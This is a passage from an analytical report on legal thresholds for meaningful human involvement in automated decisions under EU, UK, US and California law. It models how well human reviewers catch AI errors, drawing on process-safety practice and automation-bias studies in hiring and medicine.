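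On that argument the applicant would have had no one to turn to, because the lender that formally made the decision did not know how the score was produced, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed to have decided nothing. The Court rejected that argument in its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

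After SCHUFA, whether Article 22 covers a score depends more on how far the outcome depended on it than on who acted last. The scoring is still covered if a loan officer signs every refusal but relies on the score to decide. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for many employers. But if the company only processes data on an employer's instructions, the employer would normally be responsible for the decision.

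The Court set no percentage of agreement above which a decision "draws strongly" on an automated output. A high rate of agreement would not settle the question because, as when assessing automation bias, it can result from careful checking as well as from deference.

A company that stays outside Article 22 can avoid the duties the Court set out in a later ruling, case C-203/22. In that ruling, from February 2025, the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo explains that a company that considers these a trade secret must submit its claim to the competent authority or court and cannot simply refuse to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

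### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, as part of a companion proposal to the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new text would have replaced a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may take them. It would also have let organisations rely on the contract ground even where a person could have made the same decision. An employer could then have automated its rejections more openly, with less need to claim that a manager had made them.

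The amendment seems to have little support among member states. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that a draft compromise appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the resulting GDPR changes on pseudonymised data, abusive access requests, research and data breaches, but mentions none on automated decisions. The summary may be incomplete, but it is consistent with the March draft.

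Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a change.

### The UK's new Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. They generally permit automated decisions with significant effects if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the old article prohibited such decisions apart from narrow exceptions.

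Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data. Under Article 22C, the organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

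The *Data Protection Act 2018* has parallel rules for law enforcement, under which human review can remove duties even after the decision. A police force may withhold all four safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect may then never learn that software made the decision, and an officer's review replaces the suspect's chance to object.

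The reform gives employers less reason to claim human involvement. An employer that could not show real review used to need a narrow exception, such as consent or contract, which rarely suit recruitment. Now it can openly automate its rejections if it informs applicants and handles their objections. It still has some reason to pretend that humans review its decisions, because answering thousands of disappointed applicants costs money.

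### The regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles. One part of it, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses "ADM" for solely automated decisions with significant effects. For human involvement to count as meaningful, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when her review can affect the outcome;
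- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every person, every time. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the software does not count as involvement, since the designer cannot change what happens to a particular applicant, nor does entering data for the software to assess. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

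In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. In another example, a system predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift without anybody reviewing the result, so the decision is solely automated.

The five criteria resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The criteria set no minimum review time or detection rate, so a manager could meet all five and still believe a garbled transcript.

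Some automated outcomes also fall outside the rules even when no human reviews them, because they do not count as decisions under the draft. If a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, its system merely applies that choice. The ICO takes the same view of yes-or-no screening questions in recruitment, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK. An applicant who ticks the wrong box by mistake therefore has no right to the four safeguards.

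The final guidance does not seem to be out. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the ICO (2026), and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

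### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of recruitment, on the same day as the draft guidance. The study draws on evidence from over 30 employers (37, according to Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*) that spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not conduct an audit or investigation, and it did not measure how many applicants suffered harm. Because the employers volunteered, their practices may not be typical. They might be more careful than average, but the study cannot confirm this.

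The employers mostly used automated tools early in the hiring process, for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduates with little experience to compare. The tools scored CVs, written answers, psychological tests and transcripts of video interviews, much as in the hiring example. ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Such a company has good reason to want a score, because one person would need more than 20 working weeks to read 10,000 files at five minutes each.

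ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence indicated most employers were in practice using their tools to make solely automated decisions, although they said the tools only supported decisions. These employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand the candidates who would go forward, which they considered meaningful human involvement. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

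The ICO's main case study describes a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and also shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but she starts with the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, so those rejections are solely automated decisions.

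Green and red candidates applied for the same job, and the same manager handled their files with the same powers. A green candidate may get a real human decision, while a red candidate gets an automated one and is entitled to the safeguards. An employer therefore cannot classify its whole process as human just because the manager reviews some candidates carefully. The manager also neglects the files where a wrong score does the most damage. If the software mishears a good applicant and rates her red, the manager is least likely to read her answers.

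Because these employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the legal safeguards in place. Their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools or referred applicants to a supplier's policy. Many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, although a few regularly reviewed its results for bias. Many did let candidates contest a decision and reach a person through ordinary procedures, which the ICO called a good basis to build on.

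The ICO gave employers two options. They can meaningfully involve a person in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers meaningful involvement hard to achieve for organisations that receive large volumes of applications, and expects many of them to accept automation. Some recruiters may already automate these decisions. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, cited by the ICO, 37 percent of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

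The study also casts doubt on official figures for automated decisions. The regulator's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 survey in which only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using such decisions, rising to 10 percent among large firms. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and concludes that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. But the recruitment study found that employers who use this label are often wrong. The assessment also cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. These answers show that employers believe they have reviewers, and the manager in the red, amber and green example might well have said the same.

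### Three other thresholds

The AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and California's privacy rules differ on when human review takes a decision outside their scope. One way to compare them is to imagine a manager who studies every file, understands the software's score and is free to reject it, but gives the score more weight than anything else.

| Law | Words that set the threshold | Is this manager's process covered? |
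|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably not, unless she draws so strongly on the score that producing it counts as the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably not, although heavy reliance on profiling counts against the employer |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | Yes, because the software profiles applicants |
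| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Yes, because the score has the most weight |
| California's privacy rules | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | No |

The exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act covers systems that have an Annex III use, such as hiring, but pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must also fit at least one of four descriptions. It may perform "a narrow procedural task", improve the result of a completed human activity, or carry out "a preparatory task" for an assessment. The remaining description covers a system that detects patterns in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment "without proper human review".

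A program that sorts applications into folders by vacancy could qualify, but scoring software could not, because Article 6(3) always treats an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as someone's likely performance at work. The employer in the hiring example therefore cannot avoid the AI Act's duties by relying on its manager's review, even if she reviews carefully.

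New York City's law is more mechanical. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated employment decision tool for jobs in the city have had to have it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

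An employer can arrange its criteria around this test. The law applies if the software's score counts for 40 percent and the CV and references for 30 percent each. If the employer changes the weights to 33 percent for the score, 34 for the CV and 33 for the references, the law probably doesn't apply, even though almost the same people would get interviews. If a manager forms an overall impression without numerical weights, an outsider may not be able to tell which criterion counted most, and the manager may not be able to either.

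California looks at the reviewer. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, will have to give notice beforehand and explain its use on request. In many cases they will also have to let people opt out. Technology falls under the rules if a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement", and human involvement has a three-part test. The reviewer must:

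- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This test sets a high standard for the reviewer, and a manager who only glances at red candidates would fail the second part. But it doesn't limit how much a qualified reviewer may rely on the score. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision, but the regulator removed this before adopting the rules. Under the final wording, a manager who analyses each file and then follows the software every time could keep the whole process outside the rules.

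### Employers that judged themselves outside New York's law

Local Law 144 offers the best evidence of what happens when employers decide for themselves whether a law covers them. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices the law requires. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

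These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool. Others may have used one but concluded that it did not substantially assist their decisions, and the law does not require employers to publish that conclusion. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether a firm has no such tool, relies on its managers' review to fall outside the law's scope, or ignores its duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

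Nearly all the audits that employers published reported selection rates that passed the 80 percent test, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases that Laux and Ruschemeier use in their example. The tools may simply have been fair by this measure. But employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them, in which case the published audits would overstate how fair the tools are.

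The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They are only potential cases because deciding whether a tool is covered requires facts about its use that a company's website seldom shows.

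### The case for and against such thresholds

Thresholds of this kind exempt minor tools. Most office decisions now involve some software, and it would make little sense to require a bias audit for a spreadsheet that sorts applicants alphabetically. The thresholds can also give employers a reason to pay people to read applicants' files, because doing so can reduce the employers' duties. The ICO accepts that meaningful human involvement can itself be a safeguard, provided that every candidate receives it, not only those with high scores.

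The reward for human review works only if someone can tell whether the reviewer read the file or just clicked through it. A rejected applicant has the most reason to ask, but she does not know whether the manager spent five minutes on her file or five seconds. If the employer classifies the decision as human, it does not have to send her the notice that might have prompted her to challenge that classification. The employers in the ICO's study had withheld such information, apparently without realising that they owed it.

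Even real review may not make up for the rights the applicant loses. None of the five laws makes the exemption depend on how many wrong outputs the reviewer catches. Suppose the manager conscientiously reads a transcript that the software has garbled, finds it plausible and rejects the candidate. Her review may well satisfy the British and Californian tests, in which case the candidate loses the specific right to contest the decision. If the employer had openly automated the rejection under the UK rules, the candidate could have learned of it and explained that her microphone was faulty. Applicants are more likely than any reviewer to notice some errors. Some critics go further and argue that human review lends legitimacy to systems that nobody should use.

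These objections are strongest against thresholds that employers apply to themselves in private. The UK's reform reduces the incentive to make false claims by making it easier to admit to automation, and the AI Act's rule on profiling removes that incentive for the tools most likely to cause harm. Requirements to keep records also help. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request, while the ICO, in its draft, tells employers to record how a person took part in each decision. In New York, an employer that considers itself outside Local Law 144 does not have to record its reasons.

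## How much risk a human check can remove

A manager who carefully reads every file can satisfy the legal tests for human involvement and still leave many of the software's wrong scores in place. How much risk her review removes depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors she catches and how many correct scores she changes.

### One reviewer

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Suppose each output is either "invite" or "reject", so that changing a wrong output makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones she added:

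final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be e. The check therefore reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, that is, if the reviewer corrects more outputs than she spoils.

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 10,000 applications, and its software is wrong about 5 percent of them, or 500. Its managers catch 60 percent of these errors, which leaves 200. They also wrongly change 1 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 95 errors. The total after review is 295 errors, 41 percent fewer than the software made.

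Now suppose the provider improves the software until it is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time. It makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, and the same managers catch 30 and miss 20. But they also spoil about 100 of the 9,950 correct outputs. The total is about 120 errors, more than twice as many as the software would have made alone, even though the managers are as careful as before. If d is the share of errors they catch and f is the share of correct outputs they spoil, the check adds errors overall when the software's error rate is below f/(d + f), which is about 1.6 percent here. A few updates can therefore make a check harmful even if it was useful when the employer bought the software.

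The false override rate matters so much because correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones. Even if the managers caught all 500 original errors, they would still add 95 by overriding correct outputs.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90 percent of cases, checked by doctors who are right in 80 percent. If the doctors always substitute their own judgement, errors rise from 10 to 20 in every hundred patients. The doctors can help even though they are less accurate than the tool, but they have to know when to accept its answer.

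Gaube and colleagues point out that the detection rate depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's abilities and powers. If 80 percent of transcription errors leave some trace on the manager's screen, and she recognises and corrects three quarters of those, her detection rate is 60 percent. Training might help her catch more of the errors that leave a trace, but it can't lift the detection rate above 80 percent unless she also watches the videos.

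### When one kind of error does more harm

These counts treat a missed error and an added error as equally harmful. If a missed error does k times as much harm as an added one, the check helps when k·e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Suppose k is 10 and the software is wrong 0.5 percent of the time. Its 50 errors do 500 units of harm without review. With review, the 20 missed errors do 200 units and the 100 added errors do 100, or 300 in total. The check more than doubles the number of errors but reduces the harm by 40 percent, and the break-even error rate drops to about 0.17 percent. If instead the added errors do ten times the harm, the break-even rate rises to about 14 percent. At the original 5 percent error rate, review would then increase the harm from 500 units to 1,150.

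In hiring, a wrongful rejection usually does more harm than a needless interview, because the applicant may lose a job while the employer loses only an hour or so. If the manager may only turn rejections into invitations, her mistaken overrides lead to needless interviews but don't shut out anyone the software correctly selected. If she may also turn invitations into rejections, some of her mistakes will shut out applicants who should have been interviewed. An employer can therefore make the check safer by letting her overturn only rejections, though it will then have to interview everyone the software wrongly selected.

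The value of k also depends on whose losses count. An employer concerned about its own costs might set k low, since it pays for the needless interviews and may never learn about the good applicants it lost. The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, which gives the applicant's loss more weight.

### A second reviewer

Suppose the employer has a second manager review every file, and either manager can override the software. Each misses 40 percent of the software's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 28 percent of the time (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6). A second manager can also wrongly override a correct output. If the managers make these mistakes independently, the rate of false overrides rises from 1 percent to 1.99 percent.

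| Check on 10,000 applications, software wrong in 5 percent | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| Two reviewers, independent | 80 | 189 | 269 |
| Two reviewers, misses correlated at 0.5 | 140 | 189 | 329 |
| Two reviewers, misses and false overrides both correlated at 0.5 | 140 | 142 | 282 |

Even in the best case, adding a second reviewer doubles the labour but removes only 26 more errors. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors but raise different false alarms, adding the second makes the result worse.

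Letting either reviewer block an output makes more sense when a missed error is much worse than an added one. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches follows this pattern, since a match goes ahead only if both people confirm it. The employer could instead require both managers to agree before they override the software. With independent reviewers and the original software, this would leave about 321 errors, more than with one reviewer. With the improved software, it would leave about 33, compared with 50 without review and 120 with one reviewer.

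The independence in these sums is hard to achieve. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, British regulators and industry set up the Process Safety Leadership Group. Its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, warns that a second person's check often reduces risk less than expected. The checker may be reluctant to question a colleague, or may assume that an experienced colleague has done the job properly. She may confirm that a valve is closed without noticing that it is the wrong valve, because she relied on her colleague to choose it. The first person may also take less care because somebody else will check.

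The group advises analysts to ask why a checker would notice an error that the first person missed. It sees no benefit in a check if both people used the same wrong information, as when two hiring managers read the same garbled transcript. If the managers also took the same training course, they will look for the same warning signs and overlook the same unfamiliar ones. If the second manager receives only the files that the first has flagged, she will never see those that the first should have flagged but didn't.

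Two reviewers who have never met can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 30 percent. Each reviewer then catches 60 percent of all errors. But 1 percent of the easy errors and 49 percent of the hard ones get past both reviewers, which is 25 percent overall. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 16 percent.

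A second reviewer who sees the first verdict may simply adopt it, which further links the errors of the two. The same applies when the first verdict comes from a machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models an alternative in which a person and the AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. With In-Mind's figures, and assuming that all mistakes are independent, this method would be right in about 93 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the tool alone. A second doctor would be needed for 26 percent of the patients. However, the first doctor would have to diagnose every patient from scratch, so the tool would save her no time.

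### Sensitivity and threshold

Telling the manager to be more suspicious would raise her false override rate along with her detection rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) explains why using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise.

The manager gets some impression from each file that the output is wrong. This impression tends to be stronger for wrong outputs than for correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because an accurate transcript of a rambling answer can look garbled and a misheard sentence can read fluently. Sensitivity is how well she can tell the two groups apart. Response bias is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives, and it determines her threshold, which is how strong the impression must be before she overrides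 the software. A clearer recording might improve her sensitivity. A rule that she must write a report after each override would probably raise her threshold without helping her recognise errors.

Assume that the impressions from correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. A detection rate of 60 percent with a false override rate of 1 percent then implies that the centres of the curves are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. This distance is her sensitivity. If it stays fixed and only her threshold moves, her results on 10,000 applications change as follows:

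| Evidence she requires | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors left if software is wrong in 5% | Errors left if software is wrong in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 0.1% | about 360 | about 45 |
| Moderate | 60% | 1% | 295 | about 120 |
| Weak | 90% | 9.7% | about 970 | about 970 |

The most suspicious manager catches nearly all the software's errors but does by far the most damage. With the improved software, only the manager who requires strong evidence does better than no review, even though she misses 70 percent of the errors. A low detection rate is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on sensitivity, how common the signal is, and the harms and benefits of each outcome. As errors become rarer, a reviewer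 should require stronger evidence before overriding the software, unless missed errors are especially harmful.

*Beyond AI advice* applies the same theory to people who receive a recommendation. In its model, accepting more advice improves the result when the AI system is more accurate than the person, and can worsen it when the person is more accurate. Whether a tendency to agree with the software is a fault therefore depends on how accurate the software is.

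Overall accuracy can hide a change in the threshold. Suppose another manager has the same sensitivity as the one who catches 60 percent, but requires slightly stronger evidence. She misses about 243 of the original software's 500 errors and adds 52, for the same total of 295. If missed errors do more harm than added ones, her work is worse despite the equal error rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI system, because they don't show whether the interaction design has shifted people's thresholds. It reports that "hypothesis-driven" designs, which help a person weigh the evidence for possible answers without recommending one, keep thresholds close to those of people working without AI.

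Unfair outputs are usually harder to detect than inaccurate ones, partly because the evidence may lie outside the file. A misheard sentence leaves a mismatch between the transcript and the video, but a manager who reads one file at a time may have almost no chance of detecting a bias that shows up only in comparisons between groups.

The other reason is that somebody has to decide what counts as unfair. Langer and colleagues regard signal detection as straightforward for inaccuracies, but note that applying it to unfairness requires choosing a standard. There are several standards, and no decision process can satisfy all of them at once (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). In the hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a manager who rejects the unequal interview rates has caught an error under the provider's 80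 percent test, but has made a false override if the employer's standard treats the process as fair. Until the employer chooses a standard, e, d and f have no definite values for unfairness.

### The credit engineers give an operator

Chemical plants and fuel depots also rely on people to catch failures, and their engineers have rules for how much risk reduction they may credit to those people. In layer of protection analysis, an engineer estimates how often something will go wrong and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a weekly task in which the operator makes a particular error one time in a hundred, which works out to 0.52 errors a year. If an alarm and the operator who responds to it fail one time in ten, the rate falls to 0.052 a year, or about once in 19 years. The engineer adds safeguards if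 the rate is still above the target.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and the operator's response to it. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system and meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. In separate guidance on control systems, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the right action one time in ten. This might improve to one in a hundred at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of these arrangements.

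A human check earns even the tenfold credit only if the alarm, the operator and the equipment she uses to respond are independent of whatever caused the problem. If a tank overfills because its gauge has failed, an alarm from the same gauge earns no credit. An operator whose own mistake caused the problem earns none either. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) explains that the tiredness, distraction or lack of knowledge behind her mistake may still be present when she has to correct it.

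The operator also needs time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. Bridges, a consultant, recommends allowing her more than 10 minutes if she has to investigate out in the plant and more than 5 if she can do everything from the control room. He says this allowance should take up no more than half the time before the harm becomes unavoidable. These are his working rules, not a universal legal minimum. The Process Safety Leadership Group sets no fixed number of minutes and tells engineers to judge each installation separately, taking account of inexperienced operators and experienced ones who have never seen that alarm.

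A written procedure earns no credit by itself, because someone still has to notice the hazard and close the valve. Companies also need records to support the risk reduction they claim for their operators. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists cases in which HSE would refuse credit, including when the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and when she has other demands on her time.

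Many hiring managers would fail these tests. A manager who checks scores by reading the software's own transcript has no independent way to catch transcription errors, so her review should earn no credit against them. Watching the video would give her an independent source. If she also has vacancies to fill and five seconds for each file, she has neither undivided attention nor time to diagnose anything. An oversight policy that describes her duties would not change how much credit her review earns.

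Before the Buncefield explosion, according to Chambers, operators both controlled the filling of the tanks and provided the protection against overfilling. Afterwards, sites kept the operators' checks but added a final, electromechanical layer of protection. The nearest equivalent in hiring is the built-in rule that withholds a score when the recording is too poor.

### Where the comparison breaks down

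The tenfold figure is a limit on the risk reduction a company may claim for an operator, not a measurement of how well people review AI outputs. To match it, a reviewer would have to catch at least 90 percent of the errors. The managers in the invented example catch 60 percent, which would reduce errors by a factor of 2.5 even if they never made a correct output wrong.

False overrides are a larger difference. An operator who shuts down a healthy plant usually costs the company money, but she has moved the plant towards a safe state, so her mistake isn't counted when calculating how often a safeguard fails to act. A manager who rejects an applicant the software was right to invite harms that applicant. If the software is wrong 5 percent of the time and the manager overrides 1 percent of its correct decisions, even catching every software error would reduce the number of errors only about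 fivefold.

The manager's task also differs from that of an operator responding to a safety alarm. The alarm alerts the operator to a problem, and HSE's guidance calls for each alarm to have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. A wrong score of 38 looks the same as a correct one, so the manager has to find the error before she can respond to it, and the right response depends on the applicant. The two tasks are more alike when the software warns her about bad audio, but then her review can deal only with the errors that trigger a warning.

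An operator may also rarely have to act. HSE classifies a safety system as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year, and Bridges suggests that each operator may need an annual drill for each alarm to stay in practice. The managers in the invented example see an error in one file in twenty. They get more practice than the operator, but nobody tells them which files contained errors, so they may repeat the same mistake for years.

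## Whether reviewers notice errors

The managers in the invented example caught 60 percent of the software's errors. Measured rates vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave the right reading in only about 20 percent of the cases where an AI suggestion was wrong. In an older study of heart traces, clinicians rejected about 75 percent of wrong automated diagnoses. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer, but one large experiment tested professionals in hiring and lending.

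### Hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants, some with AI recommendations and some without.

The 528 applicants had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The HR professionals "hired" a person for the adding task and earned more if that person had solved more sums. The bankers lent money and kept what the borrower had repaid. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score.

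The researchers built two versions of the AI system. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version ignored both. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a peer-reviewed paper on the experiment, reports that the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned reviewers using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These reviewers therefore knew more about the software's bias than most hiring managers would.

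Professionals followed the generic version of the AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women, while those who used the generic version discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair version, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Users of the two versions afterwards gave the AI similar ratings for fairness.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Their overrides made their results worse. Bankers with the generic version got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, almost the same as bankers without AI, but would have got back 120 if they had followed every recommendation. HR professionals with the generic version chose people who solved 60 sums on average, while the AI's choices would have solved 65. (These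 figures may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants and had no separate test data.) The professionals rejected a lot of good advice, but their overrides did not target the discriminatory recommendations well enough to cancel the bias.

The Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment supports the narrower claim that professionals advised by the generic version of the software made choices that were worse for women than those of professionals without AI advice. It does not show that the software would have done less harm by deciding alone. The professionals may well have softened the generic version's bias, since it strongly favoured men and they often departed from its advice.

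The experiment did not vary employers' priorities, so the evidence about them comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer, expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Yet in the questionnaire, the full sample had rated fairness about as important as efficiency. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this is, but their answers suggest that a manager may recognise an unfair score and leave it uncorrected because it suits the organisation. These participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

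### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. The assistance raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

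The physicians were less reliable when the assistant was wrong. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the assistant contradicted it with a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases, or 65 percent. Errors were probably easier to notice here than in many other settings, because the physicians had already worked out an answer. A hiring manager who sees the AI's score first has no judgement of their own to compare it with.

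*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

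The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases without planted errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in those cases, first-choice accuracy in the other three must have been about 29 percentage points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

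The best-known earlier experiment is from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

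| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

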